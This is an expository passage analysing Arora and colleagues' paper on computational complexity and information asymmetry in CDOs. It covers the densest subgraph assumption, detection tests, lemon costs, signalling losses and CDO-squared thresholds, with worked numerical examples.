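The four-cycle condition is a borderline case. It requires (*md*²/*n*)² to become negligible next to *MD*²/*N*. The first comes to 1,296 × *N*^0.4 and the second to *N*^0.4, so the two grow at the same rate and the first is always 1,296 times as large.

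The paper doesn't work out what this means for a market of a specific size, so the figures below come from an independent calculation that puts the paper's sizes into the formulas above.

| Quantity | Formula | At *N* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | *N*^0.8 | 63,096 |
| Assets in each pool | *N*^0.3 | 63 |
| Assets in each class | *N*^0.1 | 4 |
| Lemon classes | 2*N*^0.8 | 126,191 |
| Rigged pools | *N*^0.7 | 15,849 |
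| Lemons in each rigged pool | 6*N*^0.15 | 48 |
| Four-cycles in a random network | *N*^0.8/4 | about 15,800 |
| Standard deviation of that number | *N*^0.4/2 | about 126 |
| Extra four-cycles in the planted network | 81*N*^0.4 | about 20,300 |

An honest portfolio would have about 16,000 four-cycles, give or take a few hundred, and the rigged one would have about 36,000. The excess is 162 times the noise at every *N*, because both grow as *N*^0.4. A computer can count the four-cycles quickly. Each class appears in only four pools, so the computer only has to list about six million pairs of pools and note which pairs come up twice. The count would also help identify the rigged pools, since a rigged pool would belong to about three four-cycles on average and an ordinary pool to one half.

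The example also requires more lemons than the seller has. Rigging 15,849 pools with 48 lemons each takes about 755,000 lemon assets, but 126,191 classes with four assets each contain only about 502,000. He has enough only when *N* passes 3.5 billion. At the example's size, he can rig about 10,500 pools if he uses every lemon, and the excess falls to about 9,000 four-cycles, which is still some 70 times the noise.

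The planted network assumes that the seller places his lemons at random, but a clever seller would not. He could choose them so that no two rigged pools share more than one class, which would produce no extra four-cycles. Bhaskara and colleagues warn that tests that look for one fixed pattern have this weakness, since a hidden group can be very dense without containing the pattern. Other tests measure how many links the patch has, however the seller arranges them. One uses the singular values of the table of links, which measure how far the links depart from an even spread and are quick to compute. In a random network of this size, the second-largest singular value is about 9.6. If the seller packs all 502,000 lemons into 10,500 pools, that value exceeds 13 whatever the arrangement.

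If *m* = *N*^0.69 instead of *N*^0.7, the four-cycle condition holds in the limit, and the assumption applies. But the excess falls relative to the noise only as *N*^−0.02, and it stays above the noise until *N* reaches about 10^110. Arora and colleagues write that most of their asymptotic effects are already significant at sizes in the thousands, which may be true of the losses in a rigged pool but isn't true of how well this patch is hidden.

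The seller cannot just rig fewer pools either. With a million classes, the excess drops to the level of the noise when he rigs about 1,250 pools. Those pools would hold about 59,000 lemons, fewer than the number of lemon classes, and every network contains a patch that thin. Even a buyer with unlimited computing power could not then tell rigging from chance, so his loss would come from not knowing which classes are lemons. For the loss to come from limited computing power, the number of rigged pools, *m*, has to be small enough to hide the patch and large enough that chance would not produce it. With *d* = 6√*D*, and judging only by four-cycles, *m* can meet both conditions only when each class has more than about 18 assets, and in the paper's example each has four.

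This is consistent with the assumption, which concerns what happens as markets grow without limit. But the assumption cannot establish what a seller can hide among a given number of pools. That requires running the best available tests on the actual sizes, and in the two examples tried here, the tests favour the buyer.

### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

People often summarize the result as "pricing CDOs is NP-hard." A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for all its cases would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One example is densest *k*-subgraph, the task of finding the *k* nodes of a network with the most links among them. NP-hardness describes only the hardest cases, so an NP-hard problem may be easy in nearly every case that comes up in practice.

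Mike Trick, an operations researcher, objected soon after the paper appeared that computers solve NP-hard problems all the time. The Healthy Algorithms blog post *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* replied that the paper depends on a different kind of claim. The densest subgraph assumption concerns typical networks drawn from R and P, so an algorithm that handles most cases and fails on a few peculiar ones would refute it. The post's author offered code for generating test cases so that readers could look for a good method. He thought the problem was probably hard on average, but that an improved algorithm was much more likely than a resolution of whether P equals NP.

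Relying on an average-case assumption is riskier than relying on NP-hardness because the assumption does not follow from P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved it from any standard worst-case assumption. Its relevance also depends on whether real portfolios, which sellers put together deliberately, resemble the random ones it covers.

A buyer of CDOs can't find the hidden patch by looking for the subgraph with the most links per node, although that closely related problem is easy when the subgraph can be any size. A computer can solve it in polynomial time, and *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (2026) gives a method that comes as close as desired to the best answer in time proportional to the size of the network. But every pool has exactly *D* links and every class exactly *C*, so a patch with *L* links needs at least *L*/*D* pools and *L*/*C* classes. No patch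 can have more links per node than the whole portfolio, so the method would return the whole portfolio. The hidden patch is unusually dense only compared with groups of its own size.

Investigators do find dense patches in practice. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026) describes how researchers detect botnets and coordinated fake reviews by looking for dense patches in networks that link accounts to the things they act on. Fraudsters add many legitimate interactions as camouflage, much as a rigged pool contains mostly random assets. The paper's method searches outward from a given starting point for a patch of a given size. That suits an investigator who already suspects one account, but a buyer of CDOs may have no pool to suspect. Fake reviewers may also leave much denser patches than a seller, who needs only about √*D* lemons in each pool.

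### How well the assumption has held up

Nobody has proved the assumption. The evidence for it is that attempts to break it have failed and that certain kinds of algorithm provably cannot break it. Much of this work concerns a simpler problem, planted clique, in which someone hides a group of *k* nodes, all linked to one another, in a network of *n* nodes where half of all possible links exist. A search without time limits can find the group once *k* is somewhat above 2 log₂ *n*, or about 40 nodes in a million. The known fast methods need *k* to be about √*n*, or 1,000 nodes in a million. At that size, members of the group have noticeably more links than other nodes.

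Recent algorithms have made improvements but have not passed that barrier. Guruswami and Wang (2025), in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, lowered the clique size needed in a harder version of the problem from √*n*(log *n*)² to √(*n* log *n*). According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time method for cliques much smaller than √*n*. Researchers have also shown that if planted clique is hard, so are some forms of planted dense subgraph.

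The strongest result on dense subgraphs themselves concerns sum-of-squares algorithms, a large family that extends semidefinite programming by adding more and more constraints. Jones, Potechin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest $k$-Subgraph* that these algorithms fail where the log-density method fails, even with enough constraints to take far longer than polynomial time. The proof covers hidden groups of at most √*n* nodes in an ordinary network. Arora and colleagues need patches larger than √*N* classes and √*M* pools in a network with two kinds of node, so the theorem supports their assumption only by analogy.

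*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) covers low-degree tests for larger groups. These tests add up the occurrences of small patterns, as the four-cycle count does. In an ordinary network with a hidden group much larger than √*n*, they can find the members only if the square of a member's links inside the group is at least comparable to its total number of links. The CDO condition has the same form. A rigged pool has *d* links inside the patch, a lemon class has *md*/2*n*, and the square of their product has to be small next to *D* × *C*. So the limit that Arora and colleagues derived from four-cycles in 2009 is probably close to the limit for all low-degree tests.

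Noticing that a group exists can be easier than finding its members. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2018) uses planted clique to prove another economic result, that someone who knows more than the players of a game cannot efficiently work out what to tell them to help one side most. In its construction, many cliques cover most of the network, so noticing them is easy, but finding even a constant fraction of them remains as hard as finding a single one. A CDO buyer only needs to notice that there are rigged pools, because he can then refuse to buy. Under the densest subgraph assumption, he cannot feasibly do even that, which is a stronger claim than that he cannot locate the rigged pools.

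The low-degree evidence has recently become somewhat weaker. Many researchers had relied on a conjecture by Samuel Hopkins that if low-degree tests fail on a problem with enough symmetry and some added random noise, every efficient algorithm fails too. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version for slower algorithms. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then refuted the standard version with a family of problems on which low-degree tests give no information but an efficient algorithm succeeds. His examples do not include planted dense subgraphs, and he suggests that a correct conjecture would need a further condition. Until someone finds that condition, a low-degree barrier shows only that one important class of methods fails.

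Researchers still treat the underlying problem, densest *k*-subgraph, as hard to approximate. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi, 2026) derives limits for a related problem from that assumption. Bhaskara and colleagues identified a case at the edge of the hard region that their methods could not solve in polynomial time. In a network of a million nodes with about 1,000 links each, this means finding a group of 1,000 nodes that each have slightly fewer than 32 links to others in the group, where chance would give them about one. Their methods could solve this in mildly exponential time, which might be feasible at some practical sizes.

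AI proofs have begun to cast doubt on related assumptions. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October 2026 that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that OpenAI had checked its proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and that an outside group including two of the hypothesis's originators would examine it.

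If the proofs hold up, they remove the basis for some worst-case results on densest *k*-subgraph, including the result in the 2017 paper *ETH hardness for densest-k-subgraph with perfect completeness*, which *Supermodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (2025) cites. They would not give a buyer a usable test, because OpenAI's claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial. Arora and colleagues' assumption also does not depend on the hypothesis.

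In a second episode, in November, Anthropic published a result on lattice problems, which newer encryption standards are based on. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that cryptographers who reviewed it found no practical break, because the attack would need more computation than known attacks on the standards in use. Cryptographers choose specific problem sizes and estimate how much computation the best attack on each would need. Nobody appears to have done the same for pools of assets.

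A proof that no fast test exists is far off, because it would also show that P differs from NP, and known techniques are much too weak to show that. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes an OpenAI preprint of 24 November from which two researchers derived a new minimum for the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates. For a list of length *n*, the claimed minimum is *n* multiplied by a small power of log *n*. Reviewers had not yet confirmed this result. If correct, it would be among the strongest of its kind, but the densest subgraph assumption needs a minimum that grows faster than every power of *n*.

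## What the buyer loses, and how honest sellers pay for it

If buyers cannot tell rigged pools from random ones, a trusting buyer pays the price of randomly pooled CDOs and gets something worth less. A wary buyer offers less for every CDO in case it is rigged, so a seller who pooled assets at random is underpaid. Arora and colleagues calculate both losses in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*.

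### Lemon cost and cost of complexity

In the used-car example, the lemon cost was the gap in valuations that buyers and sellers needed before they could trade. For a security, or a whole portfolio of securities, *F*, the paper defines it as

Δ(*F*, *n*) = E[*F* with no lemon classes] − min E[*F* with 2*n* lemon classes].

The buyer knows only that the number of lemon classes lies between 0 and 2*n*, so these are the expected payoffs in his best and worst cases. The minimum covers every set of 2*n* classes that could be the lemons, so it assumes that the seller has placed his lemons where they do the most damage. A buyer who fears the worst pays only the worst-case amount. A seller with no lemons must then accept that price or leave the market, as the owners of good cars did.

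The cost of complexity compares the random network R with a planted network P. The two are ε-indistinguishable if every polynomial-time estimate of the expected payoff gives answers for R and P that differ by less than ε on average. The cost of complexity is then

CoC = max (average Δ under P − average Δ under R),

where the maximum covers every P that is ε-indistinguishable from R. Without lemons, both networks have the same expected payoff, so that term cancels. What remains is the extra loss from the worst rigging that a computationally limited buyer cannot notice.

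Keith Irwin, a reader of the post at CITP, objected in 2009 that a buyer may not need the exact price, since a good approximation could be enough. But if R and P are indistinguishable, any fast method that gives roughly the right value for random portfolios gives nearly the same value for rigged ones, which is too high by about the cost of complexity.

### Losses on a single layer of CDOs

In the paper's units, a good class pays 1/2 on average, so 2*n* lemon classes reduce the assets' earnings by *n*. This is the lemon cost if the seller sells the assets directly.

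With binary CDOs, each of the *M* pools backs a fixed payment of about *N*/(2*M*). In the paper's construction, each rigged pool contains 6√*D* lemons, so its CDO almost never pays and the buyer loses nearly the whole payment. With *m* rigged pools, the buyer loses about *m* payments in total, which is the core of Theorem 3.

The loss then depends on how many pools the seller can rig unnoticed. If the buyer has limited computing power, the four-cycle condition lets the seller rig roughly *n*√(*M*/*N*) pools. Multiplying by *N*/*M* and ignoring constants gives a loss of *n*√(*N*/*M*). A buyer with unlimited computing power can rule out any patch that chance would not produce, but chance produces patches of about *n*/√*D* pools in every network, so he can still lose *n*/√*D* payments, or about *n* · *N*/(*M*√*D*).

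An ordinary senior tranche on a rigged pool loses only the defaults above the threshold, about 1.5√*D* of them, while a binary CDO loses a payment worth about *D*/2 surviving assets. The losses in Theorem 4, which covers ordinary tranches, are therefore smaller by a factor of about √*D*. Since *MD* = *NC*, all four formulas can also be written in terms of *C*, the number of assets in each class:

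| What the seller sells | Unlimited buyer | Computationally limited buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | *n* | *n* |
| Binary CDOs | *n* · *N*/(*M*√*D*) = *n*√*D*/*C* | *n*√(*N*/*M*) = *n*√(*D*/*C*) |
| Ordinary senior tranches | *n* · *N*/(*MD*) = *n*/*C* | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) = *n*/√*C* |

For both kinds of CDO, the limited buyer loses √*C* times as much as the unlimited one. With 100 assets per class, that is ten times as much. With one asset per class, both lose the same amount because the pools contain no pattern to find.

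The loss exceeds *n* only in the binary row, and only if there are more asset classes than pools. Ordinary tranches can never lose more than *n*, because one default costs all the tranches together at most one payment. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* claims in the abstract of its October 2009 version that derivatives can amplify the costs of asymmetric information instead of reducing them. For a single layer of CDOs, that is true only of the binary design. Ordinary CDOs still reduce the loss, though by less than they would if buyers had unlimited computing power.

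The table shows the gap in dollars for the earlier example of 1,000 pools and 1,000 lemon classes. It gives the lemon cost when the seller spreads the lemons evenly, and when he arranges them as harmfully as he can and nobody checks. Both calculations use the normal approximation.

| What the seller sells | Lemons spread evenly | Worst arrangement, no checks |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | $50,000 | $50,000 |
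| Binary CDOs, threshold 3 standard deviations above average | $101,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Binary CDOs, threshold 5 standard deviations above average | $140 | $690,000 |
| Senior tranches, 3 standard deviations | $390 | $35,000 |
| Senior tranches, 5 standard deviations | under $1 | $25,000 |

With the narrower margin, binary CDOs cost buyers more than the bare assets would, even if the seller is honest, because 100 lemons per pool use up a third of the margin. The wider margin nearly eliminates that loss but gives little protection against a seller who concentrates his lemons. The paper therefore lets the margin grow slowly with the size of the market.

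The last column overstates what a seller could get away with at these sizes. The overlap tests described earlier would catch a seller who put 400 lemons in each of more than about five pools, and five such pools cost the buyers of binary CDOs only about $20,000. Any five pools in a random network contain a patch that thin, so even a buyer with unlimited computing power could not rule out this loss. Limited computing power adds little to buyers' losses at these sizes, and the formulas describe what happens as markets grow.

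Sanjeev Arora conceded something similar in a comment on *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* (2009), computer scientist R. J. Lipton's blog post about the paper. He agreed that there are probably ways around the intractability at moderate sizes, but added that the market was so opaque that it was unclear how anyone could even put the network together.

### Why the authors care about binary payoffs

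Arora and colleagues acknowledge that binary CDOs are less common than tranched ones. They use binary CDOs as a simplified form of debt insurance, in which even a tranche can behave like an all-or-nothing bet because of the downgrades and lawsuits that follow a small loss.

That is a good reason to think buyers can lose more than the missing payments, but a weaker reason to expect sellers to rig pools. When a small shortfall leads to a downgrade, the buyer bears the cost of the downgrade, but the seller gains only the shortfall unless he has also bet against the security. If he has, his incentive is closer to the one in the tranched rows of the table.

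The 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* also uses the cost of complexity to rank securities. Markus Brunnermeier and Martin Oehmke had shown that measuring a derivative's complexity by counting the layers between it and the underlying assets gives odd results. Shares in a large bank, for instance, would count as extremely complex because the bank owns complicated CDOs. The paper's ranking avoids this and still matches traders' view that CDOs built from other CDOs are more complex than ordinary ones.

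### What wary buyers do to honest sellers

Buyers who know they cannot detect rigging will not keep paying the price of randomly pooled CDOs. The commentary *Complex Financial Products* says that either sellers fool buyers and make excess profits, or buyers know not to trust sellers. To find the cost of distrust, the 2012 version of the paper adapts DeMarzo's model, in which a seller shows that his assets are good by keeping part of what he could sell.

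In the paper's example, the seller values a dollar of future payments at 90 cents (δ = 0.9), and up to 20% of the asset classes may be lemons. Suppose the portfolio would be worth $100 million with no lemons, so buyers know that it is worth between $80 million and $100 million. The seller knows that 10% of his classes are lemons, so his assets are worth $90 million to buyers and $81 million to him. If buyers knew this too, he would sell everything and gain $9 million.

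They don't know it, and if he offers everything they will assume the worst and pay $80 million. So he offers only a share *q* and keeps the rest. Let *f* be what the security is really worth and *f*₀ the lowest value it could have. DeMarzo proved (Theorem 7 in the paper) that there is exactly one equilibrium in which a seller's offer reveals his information. In it, the seller offers

*q* = (*f*₀/*f*)^(1/(1−δ)),

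and buyers infer *f* from *q* and pay the fair price for that share. With δ = 0.9 the exponent is 10, so each 1% by which the security's value exceeds the lowest possible value cuts the share he can sell by about 10%. The seller's loss is then a tenth of the value of everything he keeps.

If he sells the assets directly, *f* is $90 million and *f*₀ is $80 million, so he sells only 31% of them. A seller whose assets were worth $80 million would not copy him, because the gain would be $5.5 million, compared with $8 million from selling everything.

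A single ideal CDO works much better. A senior tranche with a claim to the first $80 million is worth $80 million however many lemons there are, so buyers don't need to infer the number. The seller sells that whole tranche and keeps a junior tranche worth $10 million, which costs the seller $1 million to hold.

The same formula holds for a seller with many CDOs (Theorem 8) if *f* is the lowest expected payoff the seller could arrange with his lemons. A buyer with unlimited computing power can check that the seller has not rigged the pools, so the possible values lie close together. A buyer with limited computing power has to allow for rigging, so the lowest possible value is much lower.

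| How the seller sells | Lowest possible value *f*₀ | Value used for *f* | Share sold | Loss, as % of *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | $80 million | $90 million | 31% | 6.23% |
| One ideal CDO | $80 million | $80 million | 100% | 1% |
| Many binary CDOs, unlimited buyers | $75 million | $76 million | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many binary CDOs, limited buyers | $60 million | $80 million | 6% | 8.54% |
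| No sale | – | – | 0% | 9% |

With limited buyers, the seller does almost as badly as if he sold nothing, and worse than if he had never created the CDOs. The buyers lose nothing on average, because they pay what each security is worth. Sellers with good CDOs bear the cost, because they can show that their CDOs are good only by keeping nearly all of them. Buyers' distrust also leaves the worst-placed sellers with no reason to stop rigging. A seller who offers everything receives $60 million whether or not he rigs, so if he pooled at random, he would be selling his CDOs for less than they were worth.

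The authors chose the values for the many-CDO cases to illustrate the effect rather than deriving them from particular pools. They also set *f* at the top of each range, which fits a seller with no lemons better than one whose lemons make up 10% of his classes. With *f* in the middle of each range, the loss is 1.9% for unlimited buyers and 7.5% for limited ones, so binary CDOs still do worse than a direct sale.

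The paper gives no such example for ordinary senior tranches, where the outcome probably differs. By Theorem 4, the loss from undetected rigging is about 2*n*/√*C* in these units, or $2 million with 100 assets in each class. If the tranches are worth between $75 million and $77 million, a seller at the top of that range loses 3.1%. That is more than the loss when buyers have unlimited computing power, but only half the loss from selling the assets directly, so ordinary CDOs would remain worthwhile even if buyers could not check them.

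An honest seller would avoid the loss if he could prove that his pools contain no dense patch. Anyone can prove that a patch exists by pointing to it, but showing that none exists seems to require going through all the possibilities. Irwin suggested looking for a short certificate that a buyer could check quickly. Boaz Barak replied in the comments at CITP that nobody knows of one. He added that, for certain sizes, some patch-free networks have no such certificate if NP differs from coNP. That is a standard conjecture, and it means that some statements of this kind have no short proofs.

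### The symmetry assumption

Theorem 8 requires every CDO to have the same structure and the seller to keep the same share of each. Without this assumption, the seller's offer would be a long list of thresholds and retained shares instead of the single number *q*, and DeMarzo's formula would not apply. Arora and colleagues call the assumption plausible because buyers cannot tell the CDOs apart. They conjecture that treating the CDOs alike is the seller's best strategy, but say a proof seems difficult.

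They offer two examples as evidence. In the first, the seller puts all his lemons in a separate portfolio, gives it away and asks buyers to pay more for the rest. This fails because a seller with the maximum number of lemons could also give some away. The gift lowers the highest value the seller's assets might have but not the lowest, and his gain depends on the lowest. In the second, the seller divides his CDOs into two equal groups and keeps a larger share of one to signal that it is better. The authors report that he does best by keeping equal shares of both, but they do not show the calculation.

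These examples rule out only two of very many strategies. A seller could also vary the thresholds or keep a few CDOs whole. If some uneven offer convinced buyers, honest sellers would lose less than 8.54%. The losses in Theorems 3 and 4 would not change, because they depend on what rigging does to payoffs and not on how the seller signals.

### Objections from finance and computer science

In a January 2010 blog post, *Computational and sociological analyses of financial modeling*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma called the securities in the paper "weird binary CDOs" and concluded that a rational market would never create or trade them. The paper's own example supports him. A seller who faces computationally limited buyers loses 8.54% with binary CDOs and 6.23% without them, so he should not issue them. The higher figure assumes from the outset that he must sell many securities of this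 type. The danger is therefore greatest when buyers don't realize that they can't check the pools, and in that case the relevant loss is the trusting buyer's. Varma still thought the paper was an important account of how computational limits can make unequal information worse.

Others doubted that anyone at a bank would bother to rig a CDO. In UVAstudent's thread *Computational Complexity and Financial Derivatives* (2010), on a quantitative finance forum, a user called Costeanu argued that someone who knows which loans are bad has easier ways to profit. Costeanu added that banks would not reward the CDO's designer, since he could not claim credit for a hidden loss without revealing it to his managers. UVAstudent answered that a designer whose bank sells everything on has no need to convince anyone, because he earns his money from volume. But that better explains why he would be careless about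 bad loans than why he would concentrate them. In the model, the seller profits from rigging by keeping what is left in the pools after paying the CDOs, and this profit may become visible only years later, when the designer has already collected his bonus.

Repeated dealing offers buyers some protection. A reader of *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* asked whether a buyer who kept losing would eventually have proof of cheating. Lipton answered that the seller has an advantage but is not certain to win, so the buyer would need many losses to make a good case. The reader then suggested that all the buyers could combine their results, and Lipton did not reply to that.

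If every seller's record were public, buyers could learn a lot by pooling their results. In the earlier example, about 22 of the 1,000 CDOs should fail if the seller is honest and has all 1,000 lemon classes, whereas 212 fail under the most harmful rigging. Buyers who saw 212 failures would know that something was wrong, though a recession could have caused the same losses. The 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* argues that, for suitable sizes, buyers cannot prove tampering even after the defaults. Even without proof, buyers can refuse to deal with a seller, but this deters him only if the losses appear while he still wants their business.

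A contract could instead make the seller pay a large fine if anyone later finds a patch denser than chance would produce. Arora and colleagues point out that a seller may not know his own pools contain a patch, so a buyer who finds it by luck or heavy computation could collect the fine from an innocent seller. Limiting the fine to the price of the CDO doesn't solve this, because a buyer who knows about the patch could wait to see how the CDO performs and then decide whether to undo the sale. The difficulty applies to sellers who choose their pools under constraints, since one who assigns assets purely at random runs almost no risk of the fine.

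## What happens when pools are built from other pools

A seller who has issued thousands of CDOs can pool them and sell a CDO backed by that pool, which traders call a CDO-squared. Banks sold many CDO-squareds before the 2008 crisis. The 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* analyzes a simple case in which all *M* CDOs from the earlier model become the inner CDOs backing a single outer CDO.

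The outer CDO has its own threshold, *T*. In the binary version, it pays *N*/4 if fewer than *T* inner CDOs fail and nothing otherwise. In these units, the assets earn *N*/2 on average when none are lemons, so the promised payment is half of that.

### An example with 10,000 inner CDOs

Suppose each inner CDO has a pool of 10,000 assets, as before, and fails if more than 5,150 of them default. With 10,000 inner CDOs, the seller has 100 million assets. Each asset pays $1 if it does not default, and together the assets pay $50 million on average. The outer CDO promises $25 million.

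Without lemons, each inner CDO fails with a probability of 0.135%, so about 13 are expected to fail. If the seller puts 600 lemons in each of 200 inner CDOs, those 200 are almost certain to fail, and the expected number of failures rises to about 213. The seller sets *T* at 113, halfway between 13 and 213.

If the inner CDOs fail independently, the number of failures in the honest portfolio has a standard deviation of less than 4, and the chance of 113 or more failures is about 10^−62. The rigged portfolio can have fewer than 113 failures only if at least 88 of the 200 rigged pools survive, which is even less likely. The same outer CDO is therefore worth $25 million on the honest portfolio and nothing on the rigged one.

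The 120,000 lemons reduce what the assets earn by only $60,000. Someone who bought all 10,000 inner CDOs separately would lose about $970,000, because 200 of them fail. But the buyer of the outer CDO loses the full $25 million, which the seller keeps.

This seller would be easy to catch because his rigged pools overlap so much. If each class has 100 assets, his lemons come from 1,200 classes, and two rigged pools share about 390 classes, compared with about 100 for two random pools. The example shows only how an outer threshold magnifies a small difference in the number of failures. How many pools a seller can rig undetected still depends on the tests described earlier.

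### Binary payoffs and shared assets

Theorem 5 extends the example to a growing market. If *T* lies halfway between the expected numbers of failures for random and rigged pools, and the number of rigged pools *m* is large enough, a buyer of the outer CDO on a rigged portfolio loses nearly the whole *N*/4. On a random portfolio he loses at most about

(*N*/4) · exp(−*m*²*N*/(*M*²*D*²)),

which shrinks towards zero. Under the densest subgraph assumption, a computationally limited buyer cannot tell the two portfolios apart. His extra loss is a fixed share of everything the assets earn, although the lemon classes become a vanishing share of all classes (2*N*^0.8 out of *N* at the paper's sizes).

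"Large enough" means that *m* is much larger than *MD*/√*N*. This condition is needed because pools share assets. When a borrower defaults, every pool that includes his debt moves a little closer to its threshold. Each borrower appears in *MD*/*N* pools, so his default changes the number of failed inner CDOs by at most that many. Across *N* independent borrowers, this adds up to random variation of about √*N* · *MD*/*N*, or *MD*/√*N*. If rigging adds fewer failures than this, the proof does not show that a rigged portfolio can be told apart from an unlucky one.

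Shared assets matter when many pools can refer to one borrower, as in the single-asset version of the model, and when assets of the same class tend to do well or badly together. If each asset goes into only one pool and good assets default independently, the inner CDOs also fail independently once the lemon classes are fixed, and *m* only has to be much larger than √*M*.

The condition is stricter than necessary because it allows for a single default causing every pool that includes the borrower to fail. Suppose the 10,000 pools in the example refer to a million borrowers, each in 100 pools. Then *MD*/√*N* is 100,000, far above the 200 rigged pools, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the chance that an honest portfolio has 113 failures is still only about 10^−13. With 100,000 borrowers, each in 1,000 pools, the chance rises to about 0.4%, because a random rise in defaults now affects all the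 pools at once.

The seller must also hide his rigged pools, which limits their number, *m*, to roughly *n*√(*M*/*N*). Both conditions can hold only if *n* is much larger than *D*√*M*. Yet *n* must be much smaller than *N*/√*D*, or lemons scattered by chance would make honest pools fail too. Since there are at most *MD* classes, the theorem applies only when the number of pools is much larger than the number of assets in each.

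The paper's sizes meet this requirement, with about 63,000 pools of 63 assets each at a million asset classes. They don't work for much smaller markets, because a rigged pool needs 6√*D* lemons, which is more than the *D* assets it holds until the number of classes, *N*, passes about 154,000.

With a million classes, the theorem guarantees only that shared assets cause an honest outer CDO to fail less than about 14% of the time. That figure includes the constants implied by the steps of the proof. The proof itself leaves out a constant, and without it the chance of failure would be roughly one in 8 million, because the exponent for honest portfolios is *N*^0.2, or about 16 at a million classes. With the constants included, the guarantee doesn't reach one in a million until there are about 16 billion classes. The real chance may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

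A recession weakens the result more than shared borrowers do. In the earlier case, the default rate of good assets varies with the economy by 2 percentage points, so each inner CDO needs a threshold of about 5,620 defaults. Many honest inner CDOs fail together in a bad year, and an honest outer CDO with *T* = 113 fails about 0.6% of the time, more than four times as often as a single inner CDO. With 200 rigged pools, the outer CDO fails about 4% of the time. Rigging still makes failure about seven times as likely, but the loss is no longer nearly certain unless the investor hedges the common risk.

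### Where the outer threshold lies

The theorem places *T* halfway between two numbers, one for the honest case and one for the rigged case. The seller knows both because he decides how many pools to rig, but a buyer can calculate only the first. The result depends on this choice of *T*.

If *T* is below the number of inner CDOs that fail when the seller is honest, about 13 in the example, the outer CDO usually fails even without cherry-picking, and nobody would pay much for it. The number of failures under an honest seller also has to include those caused by lemons that random pooling spreads across the inner CDOs. If the 120,000 lemons were spread evenly, about 20 inner CDOs would fail instead of 13. With the paper's sizes and a million classes, evenly spread lemons raise the number of failures from roughly 80 to roughly 1,300.

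A threshold just above the number of pools expected to fail without lemons helps the seller, who then needs to rig fewer pools. With *T* = 30, an outer CDO without lemons fails less than 0.01% of the time, but 25 rigged pools make it fail 99.7% of the time. Fewer rigged pools are also harder to find. At the sizes the paper uses, even a buyer with unlimited computing power cannot rule out fewer than about *N*^0.65/3 of them.

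If *T* is well above the number of failures that hidden rigging can cause, rigging has almost no effect. The seller in the example could set a much higher threshold. The inner CDOs pay $4,850 each, so even if 4,845 of them fail, the rest can cover the promised $25 million. To cause that many failures, he would need more than 2 million lemons instead of 120,000.

A higher threshold costs an honest seller almost nothing, since he expects to pay the $25 million anyway, so a buyer could insist on one without searching for rigged pools. The theorem combines a modest payment with a strict threshold, and a buyer has no reason to accept that combination.

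The strict threshold makes more sense if the outer CDO promises more. With *T* = 113, the inner CDOs could support a payment of almost $48 million, nearly everything they can pay, and rigging would wipe out that entire payment. So the buyer is vulnerable when he wants a claim on nearly all the money the inner CDOs can produce, but a loose threshold can protect him if he accepts half.

Wary buyers would also make it harder for honest sellers to signal quality. If a buyer must allow for rigging and *T* is at the halfway point, the lowest possible value of the outer CDO is close to zero. Under DeMarzo's formula, an honest seller could then signal quality only by keeping almost all of the CDO.

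### Ordinary tranches

Most real CDO-squared deals had tranches instead of an all-or-nothing payment, and Theorem 6 covers these. The seller pools the senior tranches of the *M* inner CDOs and divides their combined payments again. An outer junior tranche absorbs the first *T* of losses, where *T* is now an amount of money, and an outer senior tranche bears the rest. The seller keeps all the junior tranches, inner and outer, and sells only the outer senior tranche.

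As before, *T* lies halfway between the expected losses with random and with rigged pools. The buyer's loss on a rigged portfolio is of order *mdN*/(*MD*), while on a random one it is nearly zero. With as many rigged pools as the four-cycle test allows, this gives

cost of complexity ≈ *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)).

The theorem's statement in the 2012 version gives *n*√(*M*/*N*) instead, but the formula above appears in the paper's summary table and in the last line of the theorem's proof. It also follows from setting *m* to *n*√(*M*/*N*) and *d* to about √*D*.

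Since *MD*/*N* is the number of assets per class, *C*, the limited buyer's loss is *n*/√*C*, the same order as for a single layer of ordinary tranches. Adding a second layer of ordinary tranches therefore leaves that loss roughly unchanged. It widens the gap between the two buyers because the unlimited buyer, who can check for cherry-picking, sees their loss fall from about *n*/*C* to nearly zero.

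In the example, each rigged pool costs its inner senior tranche about $150, so 200 of them cost $30,000. The outer junior tranche absorbs half of this:

| What the seller sells | Loss with 120,000 lemons spread evenly | Loss with 200 rigged pools |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 10,000 binary CDOs, sold separately | $31,000 | $970,000 |
| One binary outer CDO | almost nothing | $25 million |
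| 10,000 ordinary senior tranches, sold separately | $100 | $30,000 |
| One outer senior tranche | almost nothing | $15,000 |

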